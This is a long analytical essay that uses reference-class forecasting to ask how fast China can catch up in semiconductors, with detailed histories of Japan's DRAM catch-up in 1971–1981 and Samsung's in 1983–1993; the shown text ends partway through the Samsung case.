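# Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as precedents for how fast China can catch up in semiconductors

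## Reference classes and what it means to reach the chip frontier

Semiconductors, or microchips, are pieces of silicon whose circuits run computers, phones, cars and most other electrical equipment. American companies led the industry at first, and the Asian companies that overtook them started well behind. Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips around 1980, South Korea's Samsung overtook the Japanese in the early 1990s, and Taiwan's TSMC later became the most advanced manufacturer of processors, which it makes for other companies. China is now trying to close a similar gap with heavy state spending, while the United States and its allies restrict what Chinese chipmakers can buy. If the earlier latecomers needed roughly a decade to catch up, should we expect the same of China?

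Direct assessments of the Chinese industry don't settle how fast it can catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* reports that Wu Cheng-wen, the council's head, put China more than ten years behind Taiwan, while others had put the gap at three. Wu argued that TSMC was moving to its 2 nm generation when its mainland rival could barely make 7 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push*, a look back at the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, also puts the country a decade behind. Some of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. But even an agreed gap would not predict how long catching up will take, because the leader keeps moving. A company ten years behind might catch up in five years, or thirty, or never. Past cases at least show how long some gaps took to close.

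### Starting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a present case to use in predicting its outcome. The base rate is how often, or how fast, that outcome occurred in the class. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished this "distributional" information from "singular" information about the case at hand. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the singular information is the author, style and plot, and the distributional information is how novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

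In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Daniel Kahneman recounts how he learned this while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making in the 1970s. After a year of work, he asked everyone to guess privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He had known this when he made his own guess of about two years. The book took eight more years, though Kahneman calls the accuracy of the comparison a fluke and rests his case on the general argument.

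A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other problems. Each may be unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 65 percent. Planners tend to miss this when they think through the steps of a plan, but the completion times of similar projects already include whatever went wrong.

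The details of the Chinese case still count. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor from which to adjust, and Kahneman and Tversky tied the size of the adjustment to how well case details predict outcomes. In symbols:

forecast = class average + r × (estimate from the case's details − class average)

Here r is 0 if the details predict nothing and 1 if they predict perfectly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the class averaged ten years, the details of a case suggest twenty, and r is 0.25. The forecast is then 12.5 years. Someone who forecasts twenty years is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that r is 1.

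The formula needs a reliable class average, which is hard to get for chips. Three famous successes are a tiny sample, and forecasters remember them because they succeeded. If Kahneman's expert had recalled only the finished textbooks, he would have answered "seven to ten years" and left out the 40 percent chance of never finishing. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) found only two changes of market leadership in more than fifty years of the semiconductor industry, both in memory, and called successful catch-up "more an exception than a rule". Shin measured leadership by sales and wrote before TSMC passed Intel in manufacturing, so his count slightly understates how often latecomers catch up. It still supports a much less optimistic starting estimate than "latecomers take about a decade".

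A forecaster must also decide how wide to make the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the trade-off with books. Other works by the same author are the closest comparison but are few, while all hardcover novels give good statistics about a very mixed group. For chips, the narrow class is East Asian companies that caught up in memory, and the wide class is every serious attempt to enter advanced chipmaking, including the failures. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman called Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford the expert on how to choose. Kahneman thought Flyvbjerg would probably recommend picking more than one class and thinking further if their statistics disagree.

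There may also be no reference class that fits. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukemia, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that forecasts based on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes. A latecomer whose rivals refuse to sell it their best machines might be such a case, depending on what chipmaking requires.

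### How a chip is made

Engineers design the circuit on computers and divide it into layers. The pattern for each layer goes onto a plate called a reticle, which works like a photographic negative. The chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the steps that follow. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through the reticle, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist. Developing washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the film beneath. The fab may also fire ions into the silicon to change how well parts of it conduct.

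Then the cycle repeats for the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each aligned with the others to within nanometers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. After months of this, the manufacturer tests the chips, saws the wafer apart and packages the working chips.

Lithography determines how small a chip's features can be. Chipmakers long printed most advanced layers with immersion DUV, which shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. EUV uses extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only ASML sells the machines. According to *The chip landscape*, an OECD survey of the world's fabs, a fab needs EUV for generations of 5 nm and smaller.

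Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and the number of steps makes small error rates expensive. If a process had 500 steps and each left 99.9 percent of chips unharmed, about 61 percent would survive to the end. At 99 percent per step, fewer than one in a hundred would. Processing a wafer costs much the same however many of its chips work, so

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield).

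陳 (2026), in *三雄爭霸*, a Taiwanese commentary on the leading logic manufacturers, put yields in the 2 nm generation at about 65–75 percent for TSMC and 40–50 percent for Samsung. These figures are rough because chipmakers rarely publish their yields. At the midpoints, a working chip would cost Samsung about 1.6 times as much as TSMC, assuming equal wafer costs and equally many chips per wafer. A company can therefore make a generation of chips years before it can make them at a price customers would pay. If a government covers the difference, the company can continue for a long time, which is one reason to treat announcements of new Chinese chips with some care.

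A process generation, or node, is a manufacturing technology named after a length, such as 7 nm. The length once referred to the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current, but IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* points out that 7 nm transistors now have 15 nm gates. The names also aren't comparable between companies. By 陳's figures, TSMC's 2 nm process fits about 313 million transistors into a square millimeter, Samsung's 2 nm process about 231 million, and Intel's rival process, called 18A for 1.8 nm, about 238 million. A claim that China has reached 5 nm would therefore be incomplete without a density, a yield and a volume.

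### Memory, logic and foundries

DRAM is the standard working memory of computers and holds data while the machine is on. Its generations were long named for their capacity (64K, 256K, 1M and so on). Logic chips, such as phone processors and the accelerators that run AI, perform computations. According to the Hoover Institution, logic brought in 44 percent of the chip industry's revenue in 2022, and memory of all kinds brought in 23 percent.

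Memory and logic are quite different businesses for a latecomer. Shin describes memory as the least design-intensive part of the industry and one that demands enormous investment. A DRAM chip repeats the same cell, and for a long time buyers could swap one maker's chips for another's if they met a few specifications. A newcomer with a cheaper, more reliable chip could therefore win orders quickly. Shin adds that technical standards multiplied from the 1990s, which helped the incumbents. A logic customer, by contrast, designs its chip around one manufacturer's process, so moving to a newcomer means redoing design work and risking a product on an unproven fab.

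Neither skills nor factories automatically carry over between memory and logic chips. The OECD found that 96 percent of fabs able to make advanced logic make nothing else, and over 88 percent of fabs making standard memory make only that. This is a good reason not to average memory and logic precedents together.

Companies also differ in how much of the work they do. An integrated producer, such as Intel or Samsung, designs and manufactures chips. A foundry, such as TSMC, manufactures chips that others design, and its customers are often "fabless" companies like Nvidia that own no factories. Samsung also runs a foundry business.

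### Parity, market leadership and catch-up time

The frontier is the most advanced chip generation that any company is making in volume at a given time. For logic chips in 2026, it is 2 nm. *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported that one TSMC plant alone had reached 20,000 wafers a month by July, and *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030* (Chang, 2026) described the company as pulling further ahead of Samsung and Intel.

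Parity means making the frontier generation in volume within about a year of the leader. The volume requirement matters because a company can introduce a technology first and still fall short of parity. Samsung adopted a new type of transistor before TSMC did, and Intel was first to build a power supply into the back of a commercial chip, but 陳 still puts TSMC ahead on both density and yield.

Market leadership means holding the largest share of world sales in a segment, and it can come before or after parity. In the 2000s, Japan's Toshiba was often first to develop a new generation of NAND flash, the memory that keeps its data when the power is off, but Samsung mass-produced it sooner and led the market. Shin judged that Toshiba, still the second-largest producer, had kept a development capability comparable to Samsung's. Toshiba had therefore hardly fallen behind by the standard of parity,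 even though it had clearly lost on market share.

Companies and countries also reach these points at different times. Samsung became the largest memory producer in 1993, but South Korea as a whole passed Japan only in 1999. Anyone forecasting when China will catch up therefore has to specify whether one Chinese company catching up is enough.

Catch-up time is the number of years from a stated starting event to parity or market leadership. Neither endpoint is obvious. The count might start with the first research, the first foreign licence, the decision to invest or the first product, and this choice can matter more than anything else. Foreign companies brought chip assembly to South Korea in the mid-1960s, and Samsung sold its first DRAM in 1984 and led that market by 1992. Catching up therefore took eight years counting from Samsung's first DRAM, or more than twenty-five counting from the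 arrival of chip assembly. Measuring Samsung from its first product and China from its first state research programme makes China look slow, while swapping the starting points makes it look fast.

The date of catching up also depends on which production milestone is used. The OECD counts a fab as in production from its "first silicon", the trial wafers that show the line works, but full output comes later. China's progress is particularly hard to measure. The OECD notes that Chinese manufacturers have little incentive to disclose what they can make, and thinks its figures probably understate the country's capacity.

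### Three tasks that forecasts merge

"Catching up in chips" can mean making frontier chips with imported tools, making them with domestic tools, or making the tools themselves. With imported tools, a latecomer can buy much the same machines as the leader and benefit from the decades of research other companies put into them, but it still has to learn to run hundreds of steps together at a good yield. With domestic tools, it also needs an adequate local machine for deposition, lithography, etching, inspection and every other step, and one bad machine can spoil the yield of the whole line. Toolmaking is a separate industry, and a country can lead in part of it without making frontier chips, as the Netherlands does in lithography.

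Hutcheson's analysis for the research firm TechInsights, *Can China build an indigenous Supply Chain?*, uses the same East Asian precedents but considers chipmaking and chipmaking equipment separately, and reaches a pessimistic answer. Taiwan never tried to build its own equipment industry because it judged the task too difficult. South Korea tried and had some success with mature technology, but fell well short of the leading edge. Only Japan succeeded in both chips and equipment, in the late 1970s, when the industry still had room for start-ups. In 2015 a technology company in the Netherlands asked Hutcheson whether China could produce competitors to it by 2020 or 2025. He answered "not in the foreseeable future", and later stood by that answer but admitted he might have confirmation bias.

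Import figures fit his division. South Korea bought 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment abroad in 1989, according to Shin, while Japan had cut its imported share from 70–80 percent in 1976 to around half by 1980. The cases in the following sections therefore test different things:

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Japan in memory chips | Frontier chips with a mix of imported and domestic tools, and toolmaking |
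| Samsung in memory chips | Frontier chips with imported tools |
| TSMC | Frontier chips with imported tools |
| Samsung in contract logic | Frontier chips with imported tools |
| Attempts that failed or stalled | Mostly frontier chips with imported tools |
| SMIC, China's largest foundry | Advanced logic with imported tools but no EUV, and a growing role for domestic tools |
| CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker | DRAM with imported tools under export controls, and a growing role for domestic tools |
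| Lithography in Japan, the Netherlands and China | Toolmaking |

No country in these cases has made frontier chips entirely with domestic tools. Japan came closest, with about half of its tools made domestically. No country makes frontier logic chips that way today, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV machines from ASML.

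## Japan in memory chips from 1971 to 1981

Japan was already a substantial chipmaker when it entered DRAM. Its companies made about $560 million worth of integrated circuits in 1974, equal to a little over a quarter of American shipments, according to *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999). In the early 1970s, nearly half of the chips sold in Japan went into desktop calculators. The main producers, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric, were large electrical manufacturers that also built computers. They trailed American companies in the most advanced chips and thought this put them at a disadvantage against IBM, which dominated the computer business.

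### From 1K to 64K

The American company Intel presented a 1K DRAM, which stores about a thousand bits, in 1970 and was selling it by 1971. NEC developed its own 1K chip in 1971, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Manufacturers in Japan enter the DRAM market and integration densities are improved*. NEC was almost level with Intel by date, but this hardly mattered commercially because American companies held up to 95 percent of the 1K market.

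Japan then fell behind in the 4K generation. Texas Instruments (TI) cut the memory cell from three transistors to one, which made the chip much smaller. Mostek, another American company, reduced the package from 22 pins to 16 by sending each memory address in two parts over the same pins. Both designs became standard, and Japanese companies were well behind on both. Mostek led again at 16K, and the museum considers Japan to have still been behind in that generation.

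Japanese companies were already closing the gap in sales, though, and had 42 percent of the 16K market by mid-1979. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute this partly to a recession that delayed American investment in 16K production, and partly to the unexpected trouble the three leading companies then had making the chips. Neither the American government nor American computer makers resisted the imports much, which suggested that the market might stay open.

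Japanese companies overtook American ones at the 64K generation. They settled early on a conservative design that they could make by scaling up their existing process. American companies tried radical new designs and new processes together, and Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor all ran into production difficulties. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) reports that Hitachi became the first company to produce a 64K chip commercially, in 1980, and that shipments reached a million that year. In 1981, Hitachi had 40 percent of the world market for 64K chips, Fujitsu 20 percent and NEC 9 percent, and Japanese companies together had 69.5 percent. These shares come from *半導体の歴史* (Okuyama, 2012), a history of the industry by the president of a Japanese chip company.

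The table combines Chuma and Hashimoto's dates with Langlois and Steinmueller's market shares.

| DRAM generation | First commercial producer | Peak US share | Peak Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | Intel, 1971 | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | TI, 1975 | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | Mostek, 1977 | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | Hitachi, 1980 | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | Fujitsu, 1983 | 8% | 92% |

The dates are accurate to within about a year. Okuyama says Hitachi was selling 16K chips in 1976, before the table's date for Mostek. The shares leave out the large number of chips that IBM and the telephone company AT&T made for themselves, so they overstate the collapse of American production as a whole, although production for the open market did more or less collapse. A slump in 1985 drove out all but two of the American sellers, and in 1986 the American and Japanese governments signed an agreement on the chip trade.

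### Two generations at once

Shin thinks Japan succeeded after changing its target, and he calls the new approach the dynamic catch-up strategy. Until the mid-1970s, Japanese companies tried to match the most advanced chip already on sale. They had nearly matched the American 1K chip when the Americans brought out the 4K, and had nearly matched that when the Americans brought out the 16K.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could have gone on indefinitely:

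lag = delay in starting + latecomer's development time − leader's development time

If each generation of chip takes three years to develop, a latecomer that starts when the leader's chip goes on sale will finish three years behind, or a year and a half behind if it works twice as fast as the leader. If it starts when the leader starts, it can catch up without working any faster.

The Japanese companies began work on the next generation of chips, 64K, before they had finished with 16K. Shin stresses that they didn't skip 16K. Skipping it would have lost them the sales and manufacturing practice that came with it. In 1976, when Hitachi had just finished its 16K chip, its central laboratory was already researching 64K. Japan had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the United States.

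Alarm over an IBM plan prompted this. In 1974, Japanese officials and computer makers learned of "Future System", IBM's plan for a new generation of computers, which seemed to require memory chips of around 1M by 1980. Japan was then moving from 4K to 16K chips, and Okuyama calculates that at three years per generation it would not have reached 1M until 1988.

DRAM suited Japan's catch-up strategy unusually well. Each generation of chips stored four times as much data as the one before, so a latecomer knew years ahead what the next product would be. It could put more effort into how to make the chip and less into deciding what to make.

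To get ahead of the leaders rather than just match their timing, Japanese companies concentrated on manufacturing, where they were willing to take risks that the leaders avoided. In the late 1970s the industry was moving from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers. A 5-inch wafer has about 2.8 times the area, so a fab gets far more chips from each pass through the process, but it must also relearn how to keep yields high. American companies were making money on the old size and moved cautiously. Japanese companies moved more aggressively and had lower costs once yields settled.

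### Better chips and steadier investment

Hewlett-Packard, an American computer and instrument maker that bought memory chips in bulk, released a comparison of its suppliers of 16K chips in March 1980. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reprinted the results in *Manufacturing* (1983). None of the chips from three Japanese suppliers failed inspection on arrival, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 percent of those from three American suppliers. In use, the Japanese chips failed at rates of 0.010 to 0.019 percent per thousand hours, and the American chips at 0.059 to 0.267 percent.

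The best American supplier's chips therefore failed in use about three times as often as the worst Japanese supplier's. Shin repeats a claim that the ratio was six, but that is roughly the ratio between the best American and best Japanese suppliers.

Hewlett-Packard had an interest in shaming its suppliers into doing better, although the Office of Technology Assessment found that the industry generally accepted the results. The American companies also improved fast. During 1980, their failure rate after burn-in, which means running new chips for a while to expose weak ones, fell from 0.97 to 0.35 percent, while the Japanese rate went from 0.25 to 0.24 percent. And in a separate survey of buyers, American 4K chips did better than those of the one Japanese supplier covered. Still, in early 1980, just as 64K chips were coming to market, a buyer had good reason to prefer a Japanese supplier.

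Japanese companies also had the factories to meet the orders. Shin reports that their capital spending from 1973 to 1978 was 17.8 percent of their chip sales, compared with 12 percent for American producers. Because American sales were larger, total Japanese capital spending didn't overtake American spending until 1983. The timing probably mattered as much as the amount. After the oil shock of 1973, American companies cut back on new technology and capacity, while Japanese companies kept building.

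The difference had a lot to do with who owned the fabs. Most American companies that sold chips made little else, so a slump in chips took away the money they would have invested. IBM and AT&T were rich enough to keep investing through a slump, but antitrust rules kept them from selling chips on the open market. Hitachi, by contrast, could support its chip division with earnings from power equipment and household appliances. This was an advantage because success in the business depended on continuing to build fabs. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that the independence and specialisation of American chip companies served the industry well both before and after the Japanese challenge.

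### Credit, protection and purchasing

Japanese companies could also borrow more easily. Julian Gresser, a visiting law professor at Harvard, described their finances in *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* (1980), a report for the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade. Each major chipmaker belonged to a keiretsu, a group of companies, usually including a bank, with shared ownership and close trading ties. The banks competed to lend to fast-growing companies, preferably in industries the government had given priority. At the tax rates of the time, equity cost about twice as much as borrowed money. The central bank lent heavily to the banks, according to Shin. A chip division could therefore keep expanding through years of poor profits, and the company's shareholders, largely other companies in the group, tolerated this.

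Japan was already reducing protection of its chip market by the time it took the lead in memory chips. The government fully opened the market to imported chips in 1974, under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japanese IC-manufacturing industry continues to make remarkable progress*. The tariff on chips, which had been 15 percent for many years, fell to 12 percent in 1972 and to 10.1 percent by 1980, the same as the American rate.

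Limits on foreign factories may have mattered more than either. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) turned down every foreign request for a wholly owned chip subsidiary or a majority stake in a joint venture, and TI had to negotiate for years to settle the terms of a plant. American companies had built plants all over Europe, where local chipmakers never recovered the lead. When Japan relaxed its rules in the mid-1970s, Japanese companies were nearly ready to compete.

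The state also provided customers. In 1961 MITI persuaded the computer makers to set up a leasing company, funded partly by loans from a state bank, which would not finance computers with more than about a quarter foreign components. Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), the state telephone monopoly, designed its own equipment and had private companies build it. Four of them, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Oki, supplied nearly 70 percent of its communications equipment in 1977. NTT wanted high-quality memory chips for its telephone exchanges, and Langlois and Steinmueller think this demand helped push its suppliers towards mass-producing DRAM.

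### The VLSI project

In 1975, NTT started a research programme on advanced chips, which ran until 1981 and cost around ¥40 billion, or about $180 million. Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric were not regular NTT suppliers and were not part of it. In 1976, MITI set up a second programme, the VLSI project, which included both companies along with NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi. VLSI stands for "very large-scale integration", which meant putting far more components on each chip.

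Langlois and Steinmueller put the official cost of the VLSI project at ¥73.7 billion (about $330 million) from 1976 to 1980, of which a government subsidy covered ¥29.1 billion, or about 40 percent. MITI's successor, METI, gives the same figures in round numbers. The Semiconductor History Museum's figure of ¥110 billion is much higher, perhaps because it includes the NTT programme.

The VLSI subsidy was large enough to matter to the companies' chip divisions. It averaged about ¥7 billion a year over four years, nearly 6 percent of the value of all the integrated circuits Japan made in 1974, though that share shrank as output grew. METI estimates that subsidies to the participants never exceeded 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their sales between 1973 and 1984, compared with 1.3 to 4.1 percent for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. This comparison is misleading because the Japanese companies'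 sales included everything from refrigerators to nuclear plants.

In the early 1980s, American congressional reports and trade journals gave the project much of the credit for Japan's success, and the American industry complained of government "targeting". The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that Japan had certainly helped its chipmakers but that the effect on competition was unclear. METI credits the project with developing the most advanced methods of the time for making fine circuit patterns, and counts more than ¥2.2 trillion in sales of products that used its results in the five years from 1983. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also has no doubt that government-led research associations made Japanese chipmakers more competitive, and notes that antitrust law stopped American companies from doing the same. Neither METI nor the museum is disinterested, and the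 sales figure doesn't show how much the companies would have sold without the project's results.

Sceptics point out that the companies strongly opposed MITI's plan for them to do their research together in one laboratory. They accepted a joint laboratory to get the subsidies, but only 15 to 20 percent of the budget went to joint laboratories, and the rest paid for research in the companies' own. Much of the project's research went into printing circuits with electron beams and X-rays, which twenty years later had still not replaced light. The project originally aimed to develop the technology for a 256K chip, but MITI hurriedly raised the target to 1M after Matsushita, which was not a member, announced that it had already developed a 256K chip.

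These facts count against the popular idea that Japan won because rivals pooled their research. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the subsidy helped, since it may have done more good in company laboratories than in a shared one. Okuyama thinks the joint laboratory was important but that two other organisations contributed more. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric ran one of these, with each company doing its share of the work on its own premises, and NEC and Toshiba ran the other. The joint laboratory worked on basic technology for 1M chips, while these two organisations worked on practical technology for 64K and 256K chips. Both carried on without subsidies until 1986.

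The dates also make it hard to credit the project with the 64K chip. Hitachi presented a 16K chip at the industry's main design conference in 1976, the same year as Intel, and NEC and NTT presented 64K chips in 1978, the same year as Mostek. Japanese engineers were therefore close to the research frontier when the project began. Shin thinks the project still gave companies and officials a common direction, towards the next generation and manufacturing methods, which seems fair. The subsidy probably sped up work the companies had already started and helped several of them, rather than one or two, reach 64K together. The 64K chip would probably have succeeded without it.

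### American technology and Japanese engineers

Japan got much of the knowledge it needed to overtake the United States from American companies. AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, licensed the patents widely and encouraged site visits because it expected to gain more from other companies' improvements than from keeping the invention to itself. Japanese companies bought American licences in the 1950s and used them to learn as much as they could. According to Gresser, around 1960 MITI let IBM manufacture in Japan and take its profits home only if IBM licensed its basic patents to any interested Japanese manufacturer.

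By the 1970s much of the rest was public. Companies presented their new DRAMs at open conferences, usually in papers of about two pages. The papers didn't give enough detail to copy a chip, but a competent rival could see from them which design had worked.

Japanese chipmakers could also buy the best American machines. They imported most of their equipment in 1976, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1983 that they still bought a good deal of it from American suppliers. The Office judged that the Japanese machines then coming into use, including Nikon's and Canon's lithography tools, were no better overall than American ones. Exclusive equipment therefore doesn't explain why Japanese 16K chips were more reliable. The Office put more weight on management attention to quality, employee training and closer cooperation between designers and factories.

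The companies also had engineers who could use all this. According to Okuyama, Hitachi divided its DRAM work from 1975 among a central laboratory that studied technologies for later generations, a new development centre that turned them into products, and a semiconductor division that made and sold the chips. Kawamoto, who had designed Hitachi's DRAMs since the 1K generation, and Shimizu, who had developed the manufacturing process for them, moved to the development centre. Able graduates joined Shimizu's team every year. One of them, Miyazawa, spent about two years working on a proposal from the central laboratory to use molybdenum in the transistor's gate. The pure metal degraded the transistors and damaged their insulation, but a compound of molybdenum and silicon worked, and Hitachi used it in its 64K chip in 1981.

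Japanese chipmakers also learned from selling to demanding customers. In late 1978, IBM tested Hitachi's 16K chip for use in its large computers and found that fast-moving electric charges were wearing out the transistors. Two Hitachi engineers flew to the United States with measurements showing that the damage would not matter at normal voltages. IBM accepted this and bought Hitachi's memory for those computers for the first time. Hitachi's central laboratory then worked out more precisely what caused the wear. A latecomer cut off from the leading foreign customers would have had to find such faults by itself.

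### How long it took

Japan reached parity in 1980, when Hitachi led the industry into volume production of the 64K chip, and Japan led the 64K market by 1981. Shin says Japan took the lead in memory as a whole in 1980, which would make the time in the second column a year shorter.

| Starting event | Years to parity in DRAM (1980) | Years to leadership of the 64K market (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| First Japanese integrated circuits, 1962 | 18 | 19 |
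| NEC's first DRAM, 1971 | 9 | 10 |
| Start of NTT's project, 1975 | 5 | 6 |
| Start of the VLSI project, 1976 | 4 | 5 |

The best starting date for comparing Japan with other countries is 1971, because almost every latecomer in memory has an identifiable first DRAM. Japan took ten years from its first DRAM to lead the market, and Samsung took eight. Counting from 1976 shortens Japan's time to four or five years, but by then Japanese companies had developed three generations of DRAM and had almost caught the leader. They also moved ahead in a generation where several American companies had trouble.

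## Samsung in memory chips from 1983 to 1993

Samsung had been in the chip business for nine years when it decided to make DRAM. In 1974 Lee Kun-hee, a son of the group's founder, bought half of Korea Semiconductor with his own money, because his father, Lee Byung-chul, saw no clear future in it. The factory was poorly equipped, and Okuyama, whose account of Samsung draws on the founder's memoir and popular biographies, says the younger Lee flew to Silicon Valley about fifty times to find people and technology. Samsung offered the American chipmaker Fairchild 30 percent of the business in return for 64K DRAM technology, but Samsung turned out to lack the skills to use it. The business lost money until a manager from Samsung's television division took over and concentrated on chips for watches, where it reached 60 percent of the world market.

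Watch chips were much easier to make than DRAM, and most of the South Korean industry did even simpler work, mainly assembling chips for foreign companies. Wafer processing made up only 4.3 percent of the country's semiconductor production in 1983, according to *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Kim, 1997).

Lee Byung-chul, then 73, decided to enter DRAM in February 1983. According to Kim, Samsung wanted a new business after the oil crises, its rival Goldstar was taking sales from it in consumer electronics, and Japanese suppliers often delivered chips late. Samsung also considered SRAM, a faster kind of memory, but the DRAM market was much larger and DRAM chips were easier to design. Japan had also just shown that a latecomer could win in DRAM.

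Hyundai, another of South Korea's family-controlled business groups, or chaebol, entered the same year and chose SRAM to avoid competing with Japanese companies. SRAM proved harder to make, and Hyundai switched to DRAM in 1985. It then licensed designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but fewer than 30 percent of the 256K chips worked. Hyundai recovered partly by making 256K chips under contract for Texas Instruments, which taught it the process. It covered its costs for the first time in 1988. Hyundai had a rich parent and foreign designs, as Samsung did, so these alone did not guarantee a quick start.

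### What Samsung bought and what it had to learn

In 1983 Samsung licensed the designs of 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron, a young American chipmaker, and manufacturing technology from Sharp of Japan. Sources disagree about what the Sharp licence covered. Okuyama says it was 16K DRAM and the process for making CMOS, a type of low-power circuit. Kim says it was 16K SRAM and a 256K read-only memory, which is probably right and matches a table of licences in Joo (2019), *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea*. Either way, Samsung avoided years of basic research by combining American designs with Japanese production knowledge.

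Samsung did not learn from the licences how to run a fab at a good yield. The company started building a plant at Giheung, south of Seoul, in September 1983 and finished in six months, when American and Japanese companies usually took eighteen. By Okuyama's account, 51 percent of its 64K chips worked in the fourth month of production and 75 percent by September 1984, about the same share as at Japanese companies. A subsidiary in Silicon Valley developed products and trained engineers, because Samsung at first had no research laboratory for this work.

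Okuyama thinks people make too much of this speed. He writes that American and Japanese engineers had dug a tunnel through hard rock, and Samsung walked through it. By 1983, toolmakers had built so much of the manufacturing process into their machines that a company with enough money could buy what it needed for a whole production line. He therefore sees no point in comparing Samsung's few months with the years the pioneers took. Still, he finds it astonishing that a company could bring two generations into production within two years in a country that had made neither. His argument depends on toolmakers being willing to sell to the newcomer, as they were with Samsung, which imported nearly all its equipment.

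Samsung also hired people who had done the work before. Koreans with doctorates who came from Stanford University and the American chipmakers Intel and Zilog helped from the start. According to Han's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*, Chin Dae-je, who left IBM in 1985, helped Samsung introduce a 16M prototype ahead of Japan, and Hwang Chang-gyu, whom Samsung recruited from Stanford in 1988, developed its 256M chip.

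Samsung also attracted Japanese engineers with high salaries. Okuyama recounts that in 1986 Samsung showed a Toshiba executive around a plant it was building, and Toshiba in return showed Samsung its newest DRAM factory, in Oita. Samsung then hired the manager who ran production at Oita and built a plant with equivalent equipment. When Japanese companies cut staff in the early 1990s, Samsung hired more of their engineers. At one point, 77 Japanese advisers made up most of its foreign technical staff.

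Joo reports that as Samsung improved, foreign companies began to see it as a rival and grew reluctant to license technology to it, especially for the 4M chip they were then developing. In 1986 TI sued Samsung and several Japanese companies for infringing its DRAM patents. The Japanese companies countersued over their own patents and settled in 1987 by exchanging licences and paying royalties. Samsung had no comparable patents to trade, and a court ruled against it.

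South Korean chipmakers were still paying heavily for foreign technology when Samsung took the lead. The economist Ernst cites estimates that they paid 14 percent of their turnover in royalties in 1992 and 16 percent in 1993, with 85 percent of the money going to American companies.

### How far behind Samsung was

The table shows when Samsung first had a working chip of each generation and the range of estimates of its lag.

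| DRAM generation | Samsung's working chip | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | Late 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 | 2 to 3 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | About 1 year |
| 4M | February 1988 | 6 months to 1 year |
| 16M | 1990 | Slightly behind with a sample, first in mass production (1991) |
| 64M | 1992 | Ahead |
| 256M | 1994 | Ahead |

*Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle*, a Korean newspaper history by Moon, puts Samsung's lag at four years for the 64K chip, down from ten before Samsung developed it. For the 256K chip, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), a blog post that names no source, gives a lag of two years, while *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of the industry, gives about three. Production dates support the two-year figure, since Fujitsu was the first to sell a 256K chip, in 1983, and Samsung finished its 256K production line in March 1985.

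The date of Samsung's 256K chip is unclear. According to Kim, the South Korean government feared a trade dispute with the United States and persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing the chip. This may be why Han dates it to 1985.

Both estimates for 4M come from interested parties. Kim takes the six months from Samsung's own material. The other estimate is from the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), the state institute that managed a joint programme to develop the chip. Its *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower* says that South Korea was a year late, but also that American and Japanese companies had 4M prototypes in 1985, over two years before Samsung's working chip. The estimates of six months and a year presumably compare chips closer to production. Samsung was mass-producing 4M chips by the end of 1989, so it probably reached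 parity that year.

The sources disagree less about the final rows. Toshiba had a 16M sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's ran much faster. ETRI dates the 64M chip to 1992 in its timeline and to 1993 in its text. Han dates the 256M chip to 1999, but in a list that looks like the history of Samsung's flash memory. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported on Samsung's 256M DRAM in November 1994, when competitors were still developing theirs.

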